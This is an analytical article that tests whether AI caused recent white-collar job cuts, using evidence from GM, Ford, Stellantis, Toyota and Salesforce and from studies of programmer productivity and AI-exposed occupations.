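AI can't have started a decline that began before employers had usable AI tools. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) checked the timing across the United States, using monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from 2015 to October 2025. The study estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefit, then compared it with the group's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that a language model could affect. Exposure ranged from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

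Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a 20% to 80% lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Architects and engineers were among the groups whose risk rose.

The researchers then tested how much of the change followed interest rates. When their model ignored rates, exposed occupations appeared to suffer a large and statistically highly significant setback after ChatGPT's release. When the model let exposed occupations respond to the Federal Reserve's rate, the setback was no longer statistically significant, and including it raised the share of variation explained by less than 0.001.

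Interest rates and AI use both rose during 2023, so this kind of model can't cleanly separate their effects. Part of the rise in risk was also a return to normal after an unusually good start to 2022. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk for computing staff did increase after ChatGPT's release, so the timing there doesn't rule out AI. The records also stop before the more capable AI agents of 2026. Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, one of the researchers, believes AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, which is compatible with the study if AI has prolonged a slump it didn't start.

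Adverts for software developers fell and then partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most adverts between May 2022 and May 2026 but recovered the most in the final year. Software adverts have risen almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits code on instruction, while adverts for all jobs have fallen 7%. If coding tools had been the main cause of the slump, adverts should have kept falling as the tools improved.

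But the recovery may have other explanations, including the restored tax deduction. Senior posts made up 71% of the increase in software job adverts, so firms may still be using AI to do without juniors. Software job adverts also remain 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while job adverts overall have returned to that level.

### Was the cut a percentage target?

A finance department that needs to save 10% often asks every department for 10%, but AI affects departments unevenly because it can do much more of some jobs than others.

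| Department | Staff | Cuts under a 10% target | Cuts if AI takes over work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software testing | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Purchasing | 300 | 30 | 20 |
| Crash tests and prototypes | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

A breakdown by department would help tell the two cases apart, though the difference is less clear in practice. A department head with a 10% target may cut the people whose work AI can cover, so AI affects who loses their job even though the budget sets the number. Executives who expect AI to save 10% everywhere may also set a flat target, so an even cut doesn't rule out AI as a motive.

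GM's US salaried staff fell 19% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its US hourly staff rose from 46,000 to 47,000. AI could explain this pattern, since it can do more office work than assembly work, but so could the closure of the Cruise robotaxi business or the reversal of a boom in office hiring. GM doesn't publish the breakdown by department that would help to separate these explanations.

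GM could afford its staff. Its adjusted free cash flow, roughly the cash left after running the car business and investing in it, averaged about $10 billion a year from 2022 to 2025, according to slides by its finance chief. The average from 2015 to 2021 was about $3 billion. GM also sold 25% more vehicles in the United States in 2025 than in 2022.

In October 2025 GM laid off more than 200 salaried staff, mostly at its technical centre in Warren, Michigan. It told them the reason was "business conditions", days after raising its profit forecast, according to Bloomberg's *GM Cuts Hundreds of Salaried Workers as Part of Profit Push* (2025). A policy of trimming office costs in good years can explain such cuts, but weak finances can't.

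### The Detroit count

The widely repeated figure of 20,000 lost office jobs comes from CNBC's *Detroit automakers have cut over 20,000 U.S. salaried jobs as AI looms* (2026), which used company filings and employment data. The table gives the article's figures for US salaried staff. The 2020 figure for Ford, the 2020 total and the joint 2022 figure for Ford and Stellantis were calculated from the others by addition and subtraction.

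| Company | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | Fall from own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 48,000 | 58,000 | 47,000 | 11,000 (19%) |
| Ford | 36,000 | 44,000 with Stellantis | 30,700 | 5,300 (15%) |
| Stellantis | 15,000 | 44,000 with Ford | 11,000 | 4,000 (27%) |
| All three | 99,000 | 102,000 | 88,700 | 20,300 (19%) |

CNBC got 19% by adding the three companies' separate peaks, GM's in 2022 and the other two in 2020. The sum is 109,000, but the companies never employed that many people at the same time. The fall from their combined peak of 102,000 in 2022 is 13,300, or 13%, and the fall from 2020 is 10,300, or about 10%. All three percentages are correct, but an article that dates the 19% fall from 2022 is wrong.

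Ford and Stellantis together employed about 51,000 salaried staff in 2020 and 44,000 in 2022, so roughly 7,000 of their 9,300 lost jobs had gone by then. Those 7,000 are about a third of the 20,300 in the headline, and they were lost too early for generative AI to have replaced them.

GM's job losses all came after 2022, so their timing alone doesn't rule out AI as a cause. But GM had added 10,000 US salaried staff in the two years before that workforce peaked, and by the end of 2025 it had only about 1,000 fewer than in 2020. Most of the cut therefore reversed that expansion, though the people who left were not necessarily the ones GM had recently hired. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, about 5,000 salaried staff accepted buyouts that GM offered as part of a plan to save $2 billion. Over-hiring doesn't explain the job losses at Ford and Stellantis, whose salaried staff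 had already peaked in 2020.

Offshoring also explains little of GM's decline. The company's salaried staff fell from 81,000 worldwide at the end of 2022 to 68,000 three years later, and the US share fell from about 72% to 69%. In the headcount decomposition, the lower US share accounts for about a sixth of the American loss. That probably overstates the effect of offshoring, because closing Cruise, an American business, lowered the US share without sending any work abroad. GM's salaried staff outside the United States also fell, from about 23,000 to 21,000, though engineering work could still have moved abroad while GM cut other jobs there.

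CNBC tied the reductions in general to software-defined vehicles, autonomous and electric cars and, "most recently", AI. It also noted the companies had earlier given cost-cutting as a reason for job cuts. Some retellings simplified this. The Next Web's summary dates the whole 19% from 2022. CBT News' *Detroit Three cuts 20,000 salaried jobs, AI threatens to eliminate thousands more* claims that AI, "not the economy", is driving the next wave of cuts, but attributes Ford's past reductions to restructuring around electric vehicles.

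The machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor goes further. It attributes all the losses directly to AI, dates them from 2022 and classifies them as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that AI had directly harmed workers. It gives no evidence that an AI system took over any of the jobs, and about 7,000 of them had disappeared before 2022. A researcher using the monitor to count job losses would attribute all 20,000 to AI.

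### What Toyota shows

If AI made office staff unnecessary, rival carmakers with access to the same tools should also have cut theirs. But CNBC reported that Toyota increased its American white-collar workforce by about 31% between 2020 and 2025, to roughly 47,500.

The 47,500 figure almost certainly covers Toyota's entire US workforce, including factory workers. Toyota (2020) reported that it directly employed over 36,000 people in the United States, and Toyota (2026) gave a total of nearly 48,000. If all 47,500 worked in offices, Toyota would have almost nobody to run its 11 American plants. Growth from about 36,300 to 47,500 is 31%.

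Industry totals make the white-collar interpretation even less plausible. Japanese-brand carmakers together had 108,970 direct US employees in 2025, including assembly workers, according to a study by Prusa that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association supported. Only 8,163 of those jobs were in research and design, according to the association's own report, JAMA (2026).

Much of Toyota's growth therefore probably came from factory work. Its North Carolina battery plant, which officially started production in November 2025, is due to create up to 5,100 jobs, according to Toyota (2025). That would be almost half of the increase. Toyota's workforce grew while GM's fell from about 104,000 in 2022 to 94,000 in 2025, but this doesn't show whether Toyota added or lost engineers and office staff.

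Ford and Stellantis make a better comparison for GM, because CNBC counted the same kind of staff at all three. Since 2022, the two companies have together lost about 2,300 salaried staff, or roughly 5% based on rounded totals, against GM's 19%. All three could buy the same AI tools. If those tools had eliminated the same share of office jobs at every carmaker, they could explain at most about 5 percentage points of GM's 19% loss, unless Ford and Stellantis had been expanding for other reasons. The rest would come from something particular to GM, such as Cruise or its earlier hiring.

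Even if an accurate count showed that Toyota's office staff had grown, it would prove only that access to AI doesn't force a carmaker to shrink. AI could still have contributed to the layoffs in Detroit, because GM might use the tools more heavily, or Toyota might use the time they save to develop more models. Toyota also has different products and finances, and CBT News attributes its growth to hybrid cars and a commitment to invest up to $10 billion in the United States. Hiring between the companies would also distort the comparison. If Toyota hires an engineer whom GM has laid off, the comparison shifts by two jobs even though the industry has lost none.

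### Paying for AI out of payroll

Atlassian presented its 2026 layoffs as a way to pay for AI, but at the largest technology companies the savings from layoffs can be small compared with AI spending. Amazon told investors in February 2026 to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres and chips. It had cut 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which would save about $7.5 billion a year if each job cost $250,000. That is less than 4% of the planned spending, too little to pay for the data centres.

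Job cuts could still protect reported profits. A company counts salaries as a cost in the year it pays them but spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If it buys $6 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, its profits fall by $1 billion a year, and cutting 4,000 jobs at $250,000 each would cancel that out. The chips keep reducing profits for years after the purchase, so job cuts made to pay for AI may come years after the spending.

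If companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI, the cuts should reach departments that make little use of it, since savings on any salary can fund the spending. The cuts should also be deepest at companies whose AI spending is large compared with their profits. An analyst can't distinguish these cuts from ordinary cost-cutting using staff records alone, and needs a budget document or a statement like Atlassian's that links the savings to AI spending.

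Carmakers fit this explanation less well than companies that build data centres, because they can rent AI instead of building the computers to run it. GM's interest in AI shows most clearly in its hiring. According to CNBC, the Detroit companies were advertising more than 2,000 US jobs in May 2026, of which nearly 400 involved AI, and more than 250 of those were at GM. GM's IT layoffs that month were partly meant to make room for staff with other skills, according to Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026).

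At $200 a month each, AI subscriptions for all 30,700 of Ford's US salaried staff would cost about $74 million a year, the same as employing 420 engineers. Heavy use of AI agents could cost several times that. Ford's tariff bill for 2025 was 27 times the subscription cost.

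## Whether AI could do the work when the jobs were cut

A carmaker can easily afford AI tools, but buying them doesn't mean they can do an engineer's job. A claim that AI replaced a team has to pass a test with three steps:

1. Ability: when the company decided on the cut, could an AI system available to it do the team's tasks?
2. Use: was that team using the system, and not just some other part of the company?
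3. Output: did the work continue at the same volume and quality with fewer people?

If a claim fails on ability or use, AI did not replace the team, although the company may have cut jobs to pay for AI or because managers expected the tools to improve. If it fails on output, AI took over only part of the work, and the rest went undone or was left to colleagues. A claim that passes all three steps can still be wrong, because a budget cut might have removed the same jobs anyway.

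Whether AI could do the work depends heavily on the year the jobs were cut. When Ford cut 3,000 white-collar jobs in August 2022, the leading AI assistant for programmers was GitHub Copilot, which had gone on general sale two months earlier and suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. ChatGPT came out three months later. What AI can do in 2026 is irrelevant to whether it replaced those 3,000 people. Nor does a disappointing result from 2023 show that AI can't have replaced anyone this year.

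### What coding tools could do, and when

The evidence is better for software than for any other kind of engineering, because developers' tools record almost everything they do. A developer saves work in commits, which are small bundles of changes with a description. One or more commits make up a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the product. A release is a finished version that users can install.

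*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. The last column gives the paper's estimate of how much adopting each generation, on top of the earlier ones, raised a developer's commits.

| Available from | What the tool does | What the developer does | Rise in commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Suggests code during typing | Writes the program and accepts or rejects suggestions | 40% |
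| Early 2025 | Edits many files and runs tests | Watches, corrects and approves | 140% |
| May 2025 | Works alone and hands back a pull request | Assigns the task and reviews the result | 180% |

Older studies tested weaker tools, so their results are not a good guide to agents that can finish a whole task alone. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials in which companies gave randomly selected developers an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%. A later trial, using tools from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI.

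### Two studies of programmers in 2026

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

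Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at once, such as pressure from the target. Using it, they attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers in early 2026, and some of it may also be due to AI, since better models and automated reviewers became available to everyone then. The researchers put the full effect between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

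The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is the study's main evidence that quality held up.

That evidence is limited, because a reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem, and people were reviewing code less closely. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026,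 human reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately. The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. The table's last column converts each gain into the share of the original staff needed to produce the original amount.

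| What the analyst counts | Output per developer with AI | Staff needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

An analyst who counts commits would conclude that the firm could dismiss almost two-thirds of its developers, while one who counts releases would conclude that it could dismiss less than a quarter. The labour-per-unit term in the headcount decomposition has the same weakness because it depends on the unit chosen. Releases are closest to what customers pay for, but they don't measure value either. Developers launched more new apps in four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

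### Why more code need not mean fewer programmers

The gains shrink because someone still has to decide what to build, check the changes and take responsibility for a release. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage as a combination of the output of the stage before it and human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A while human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

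G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily extra output can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Even if AI wrote perfect code instantly, the firm would still need most of its reviewers unless AI took over reviewing as well.

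AI is already relieving the later stages to some extent, for example through the automated reviewers at He and colleagues' company. An article from MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, also argues that the benefit depends on whether AI relieves those stages. Both studies use data that end by the spring of 2026, and coding agents have improved since then, so the later stages could be less of a bottleneck now.

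A company can also use the extra capacity to build more. At He and colleagues' company, which had a strong commitment to AI, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have risen by about half. Some of them were managers who had returned to programming, so this isn't a measure of hiring. The tools were cheap enough to make replacing engineers tempting. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year, which is around 6% of the cost of a $175,000 engineer.

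The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though this may be because more productive people use AI more. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A carmaker with decades-old systems would probably gain less from the same tools than a young software firm.

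### Mechanical design and simulation

Mechanical engineers had software that could propose shapes for parts well before they had chatbots. An engineer enters the loads a part must carry, the points where it attaches and the material, and the program searches for a light shape that is strong enough. In 2018 GM and the software company Autodesk showed a seat bracket designed this way. It replaced eight parts with one and was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. The engineer still had to choose the loads, check that a factory could make the part at a reasonable cost, and fit it into the rest of the car.

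Simulation has changed more recently. A conventional crash or airflow simulation divides the car into millions of small elements and calculates the physics of each, which can take hours or days. An AI model trained on thousands of past simulations can estimate the result for a new shape in seconds. Ansys, a large maker of simulation software, launched such a product in January 2024. The model is reliable mainly for shapes similar to those in its training data, so engineers use it to discard poor designs early and run the full calculation on the few that remain. Since 2025, coding agents have also been able to write the scripts that set up simulations and process the results.

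AI could not do a mechanical engineer's whole job in 2022, but in 2026 it can do a growing number of the separate tasks. There seems to be no study of mechanical engineers' output comparable to the two on programmers. Chemello (2026) reports in *GM Fully Believes AI Will Help Make Its Cars Better And Faster* that GM expects AI to help it make better cars faster, and asks whether savings now will cost the company later. We can't infer from GM's expectation how many engineers it will need.

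The October 2025 layoffs at GM are the closest thing to a test of whether AI could do the work. CBT News reports that the more than 200 people laid off were computer-aided design (CAD) engineers, who use software to draw parts and assemblies. AI could plausibly do such work, but GM blamed business conditions and has not publicly described any system that took over the drawings. Its 2026 job adverts in Bengaluru suggest that at least some of its simulation work still needed people. There is no public evidence that GM used AI in place of the CAD engineers, or of what such a system produced, and offshoring would be worth checking first.

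### Quality inspection by camera

AI could inspect parts years before it could write useful software. Factories have used cameras with hand-written rules for decades, for example to check that a hole is within a millimetre of its correct position. Neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures of good and bad parts, made it possible to look for faults that are hard to describe in rules, such as scratches and hairline cracks. Cognex, a maker of industrial cameras, bought a specialist in neural-network inspection in 2017. In 2018 Audi was introducing neural networks to find cracks in pressed sheet metal at its Ingolstadt plant. The timing therefore doesn't rule out AI as a cause of inspectors' job losses in 2022, though it does for software developers' job losses.

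Cameras reduce the checking people have to do but don't eliminate it. Suppose a plant fits 100,000 connectors a day and 100 of them are faulty. A camera that catches 99% of the faults and wrongly rejects 1% of the good connectors will flag 99 faulty ones and 999 good ones. People then check about 1,100 connectors instead of 100,000, and one fault gets through. The plant needs far fewer inspectors, but it still needs some because only about one alarm in eleven is real.

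An inspector, usually an hourly worker, looks for a loose connector, while a quality engineer finds out why connectors keep coming loose and then changes the design, the tool or the supplier. Ford and other carmakers now use AI cameras on their assembly lines. The images can help a quality engineer spot a pattern, but a camera can't see a fault inside a sealed part or a weakness that appears after 50,000 miles. Anyone who claims that cameras replaced quality engineers has to show that the engineers mainly did visual checks. Carmakers publish very little about inspection staffing, so outsiders can rarely get as far as testing output.

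### GM's IT department

On May 11, 2026, GM began telling 500 to 600 salaried IT workers that it was cutting their jobs. The American Bazaar (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that this was about 10% of the department. Most of them worked in Austin, Texas, and Warren, Michigan, but the cuts were global. GM gave no breakdown by site, according to *GM cuts 500-600 salaried IT roles in global cost and workforce review* (Mishra, 2026), so outsiders can't easily check whether any of the work moved abroad.

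Press accounts disagree about GM's motive for the layoffs. Bloomberg reported that GM wanted to cut costs and make room for people with other skills. The Next Web's *GM is firing 600 IT workers and hiring AI engineers* describes the layoffs as a swap of skills rather than a way to save money. GM's statement about "transforming" the department fits either account.

GM's job adverts suggest that swapping IT staff for people with AI skills explains at most about half of the cut. GM was advertising more than 250 AI roles across the whole company, and it wanted people for the IT department who could build AI agents, work with data and write cloud software. Even if all those roles had been in IT, they would have replaced only 42% to 50% of the people who left, although GM may have advertised more jobs later. Where GM did replace a programmer with an AI specialist, a person still does the work,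 so AI didn't replace the programmer.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI could do the jobs GM didn't refill. By May 2026, agents could write and test much routine code. But The Next Web describes the people who left as maintaining older IT systems, and He and colleagues found little gain from AI on older code in data that ended in April 2026.

The evidence that GM used AI for the work it cut is weak. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that AI was writing the company's self-driving code, according to *GM's CEO* (South, 2026). IBTimes UK's *General Motors Layoffs Signal Brutal Shift as 600 Software Roles Vanish* gives the share as 90%. But the people who lost their jobs were not on the team that writes that code. The best evidence about them comes from one anonymous programmer, who told CNBC that GM was pushing AI for everyday work and that it made programmers much more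 productive, but only if they understood the business. GM has published nothing on whether its IT department gets as much done as before, so the output step remains unverified.

### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce, a customer-management software company, has the best-documented case of a large workforce shrinking as AI took over its tasks. Most of the evidence comes from Salesforce itself, which sells the AI system involved, Agentforce. The affected staff answer customers' technical questions. Salesforce calls many of them support engineers, but they don't design products.

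Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that support staff had fallen from 9,000 to 5,000. The Next Web dates this statement to May 2026, but *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported reactions to it in early September 2025. The relevant AI is therefore the 2025 version of Agentforce, which Salesforce had put on its help website around the beginning of that year.

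That version passes on ability and use, at least for routine questions. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes Benioff as saying that AI had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers and people had held another 1.5 million. According to HR Dive, he said on the company's earnings call that the AI had held its 1.5 million over nine months. The reported cut, from 9,000 people to 5,000, is about the right size for that split. Without AI, 9,000 people handling all 3 million conversations would have had about 333 each. With AI handling half, 5,000 people had 300 each.

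This match is less convincing than it looks. Three hundred conversations in nine months is fewer than two per working day, so either each one took hours or the staff had a lot of other work. Either way, the AI's share of conversations may be much larger than its share of the work, especially if it handled the easy questions. Customers may also ask an AI things they would once have looked up, which would inflate the total number of conversations.

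Benioff said satisfaction scores were nearly identical for AI and human conversations. If the AI took the easier questions and people took the harder ones, those scores don't show that the AI would do as well on the hard ones. Salesforce later reported that the AI resolved 63% of customers' questions. If the company counts unresolved conversations as handled, more than a third of the conversations the AI handled still needed a person or ended without an answer. A former employee wrote on LinkedIn that the AI was "not ready for primetime" and accused Benioff of lying.

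It is also unclear how the 4,000 jobs disappeared. Salesforce told People Matters that the number of support cases had fallen and that it no longer needed to refill support engineer jobs. It has separately described moving "hundreds" of support engineers to other roles. If 2% of staff quit each month, the national average, about 1,500 of the 9,000 would leave over nine months, and moving as many as 1,000 more would bring the total to 2,500. The other 1,500 or so must have quit at a faster rate, been laid off, or left before Agentforce arrived. Benioff gave no date for the 9,000. If that figure is from a much earlier year, AI can't account for the whole fall.

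The AI's share has grown since. *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the AI had handled 4 million inquiries by May 2026, twice as many as people had. If these figures count the same things as Benioff's, the AI handled 2.5 million inquiries after September 2025 and people only about 500,000. This is stronger evidence that the AI can do the work than anything available when the cuts became public, but it can't show that the 2025 version could have done as much.

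Other companies with similar tools made different choices. Mitchell notes that Salesforce's rival ServiceNow kept its support headcount steady while its AI handled 75% of queries. The Swedish payments company Klarna went further than Salesforce and then had to bring people back, so a good satisfaction score soon after a cut isn't enough to pass the output step.

### Is there an engineering team that passes?

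We found no engineering team for which public evidence documents all three steps. The evidence on Salesforce's software developers comes fairly close. According to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026), Benioff said in 2026 that the company would not hire more software engineers the following year and credited AI with a 30% gain in productivity. His example was a 231-day software migration that the company completed in 13 days with Claude Code. Migrations suit AI unusually well, because the old system shows exactly what the new one must do, and the much smaller average gain suggests that most work doesn't speed up as much. A 30% gain would let the company do the same work with 23% fewer engineers, but Benioff announced only that hiring would stop.

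Two months later Salesforce did cut engineers. It filed notices for 133 layoffs in Washington state and San Francisco, and the 59 in the Washington notice were mainly in engineering roles. The filings don't mention AI (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). According to the Washington notice, neither relocation nor contracting out caused the layoffs. Salesforce was growing and hiring senior engineers from Microsoft. AI could have done some of the laid-off engineers' tasks, and the company was using it, but Salesforce has not said which teams lost engineers or whether those teams still deliver as much.

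He and colleagues' company has the opposite gap. Its records show what the AI could do, who used it and how much those people produced, but not what happens when a team shrinks, because the number of people submitting code rose. To pass the test, a company would need to publish a team's staffing, AI use and releases from before and after a cut, and keep reporting faults in the team's work for long enough to include those that reviewers missed.

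## Comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI across many firms

No company has published records that would settle whether AI replaced one of its engineering teams, so economists have looked for AI's effect across many firms. If AI is replacing people, employment should fall in occupations whose work AI can do, compared with occupations whose work it can't. This comparison requires a score for how much of each occupation's work AI can do, and a way to account for everything else that has affected employment in those occupations.

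### How occupations get an exposure score

The most widely used exposure scores come from ratings of the tasks that the US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists for each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published these ratings in 2024, some made by people and some by GPT-4. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, so an occupation with four tasks at 1, four at 0.5 and two at 0 scores 0.6.

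Other scores come from records of what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the company's model, Claude, to O*NET tasks and classifies each conversation as "automative" or "augmentative". In automative use, people hand over a task, such as formatting a document. In augmentative use, they work with Claude, for example to refine a draft or understand an explanation. These records reflect real work, but only that of Claude's users. An occupation's score often differs between ratings and usage records, although programmers rank near the top in both.

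A high rating on either kind of score means that AI could speed up much of the work, not that it replaces workers. A firm might respond by employing fewer people or by doing more. The scores also group quite different engineers together. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) divides occupations into five groups of rising exposure, and the top group includes programmers and computer hardware engineers, but also manufacturing engineers and mechanical engineers, a category that covers automotive engineers. The evidence that AI can do the work is much stronger for programming than for designing a crankshaft.

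### Difference-in-differences, with a control for each firm

Economists usually combine the scores with difference-in-differences, the method He and colleagues used to study programmers. If employment falls 10% in exposed occupations and 4% in unexposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 6 percentage points. This estimate is right only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same proportion without AI, an assumption called parallel trends.

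Falling sales or a budget cut at particular firms can break that assumption, so researchers often add a control for each firm in each month. In slightly simplified notation, the regression that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use is:

log E[y(f, q, t)] = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t)

Here y is the number of people that firm f employs in exposure group q in month t, and E[y] is its expected value. The researchers run the regression separately for each age group. The term α is the firm's usual number of staff in that exposure group, which allows for some firms employing more programmers than others. The term β accounts for anything that affects all the firm's exposure groups equally that month. The term γ is the change in group q's employment since just before ChatGPT's release, relative to the least exposed group.

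Suppose a firm has 100 young employees in its least exposed jobs and 100 in its most exposed jobs. After a bad year it has 90 and 81. The 10% fall that both groups share goes into β, and γ is ln(81/90), or −0.105, a shortfall of 10%. A company-wide hiring freeze therefore doesn't affect γ. But if a firm cuts every group by the same proportion to pay for AI, those cuts also go into β, and the regression doesn't count them as an effect of AI.

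### How offshoring can look like AI

Suppose firms could move 800 of every 1,000 exposed jobs abroad, but only 200 of every 1,000 unexposed jobs. Over three years, offshorable jobs fall by 12% and other jobs by 2%, and AI affects none of them.

| | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshorable jobs lost | 96 of 800 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0 |
| Other jobs lost | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 0 |
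| All jobs lost | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 6 points |

An analyst who looks only at the bottom row will attribute a loss of 6 percentage points to AI. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs separately for offshorable and other jobs gives the right answer, zero. In a regression, the equivalent is a term that lets offshorable jobs follow their own path over time. If AI had also eliminated 5% of exposed jobs, the gap would be 5 points in each of the first two rows and 11 in the bottom row.

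Controlling for each firm in each month would not fix the error. A company that moves its design work abroad but keeps its factory loses exposed jobs and not unexposed ones, so γ would still include that loss.

The correction also needs a good measure of offshorability. Suppose the analyst's measure is wrong about one job in five. Among the jobs it labels offshorable, exposed jobs then fall by 11.4% and unexposed jobs by 7%, because half of the unexposed jobs with that label aren't really offshorable. The gap is 4.4 points, and it is the same among the jobs labelled not offshorable, so the correction removes only about a quarter of the false effect. If firms could offshore every exposed job and no unexposed job, the correction would be impossible, because there would be no exposed and unexposed jobs with the same offshorability to compare.

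Researchers test for confounders by checking pre-trends, the trends in the years before the treatment. If companies were already moving exposed jobs abroad in 2019, those jobs should already have been falling behind less exposed ones. But this check can't detect a confounder that arrived at the same time as AI, and the end of over-hiring, higher interest rates and the Section 174 tax change all came in 2022. Remote work could be another confounder, since it spread from 2020 through many of the occupations that score highest for AI exposure. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, whose schooling the pandemic disrupted.

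### Young workers on ADP payrolls

The study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

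Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss, so the 19% gap does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Some of the people who would have become programmers probably took other jobs, which widens the gap by shrinking the more exposed occupations and enlarging the less exposed ones. If 50 people switch from an exposed occupation of 1,000 to an unexposed one of 1,000, the first ends up about 10% smaller than the second, even though nobody is out of work.

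The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. For 22- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in automative use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower, while augmentative use was not associated with a significant change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education or remote work would not naturally produce both this pattern and the difference between age groups. Offshoring might produce part of the pattern, because a task that someone can give Claude in one instruction may also be easy to give to a contractor abroad.

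Controlling for education weakens the result most. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Control added | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
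| Remote work, from job adverts | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

After controlling for the share of graduates, the estimate is at best marginally significant. The researchers reply that AI's effect may work through education, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, controlling for education removes some of the effect they want to measure. They therefore present the estimates with and without that control as a range. The most and least exposed occupations also barely overlap in their share of graduates, which never exceeds 35% in the least exposed fifth.

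The pre-trend check also raises a problem. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost ground from mid-2020. Frank and colleagues found a similar early deterioration in unemployment records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, so a return to normal should have stopped there. Instead, the gap widened by about another 17 points.

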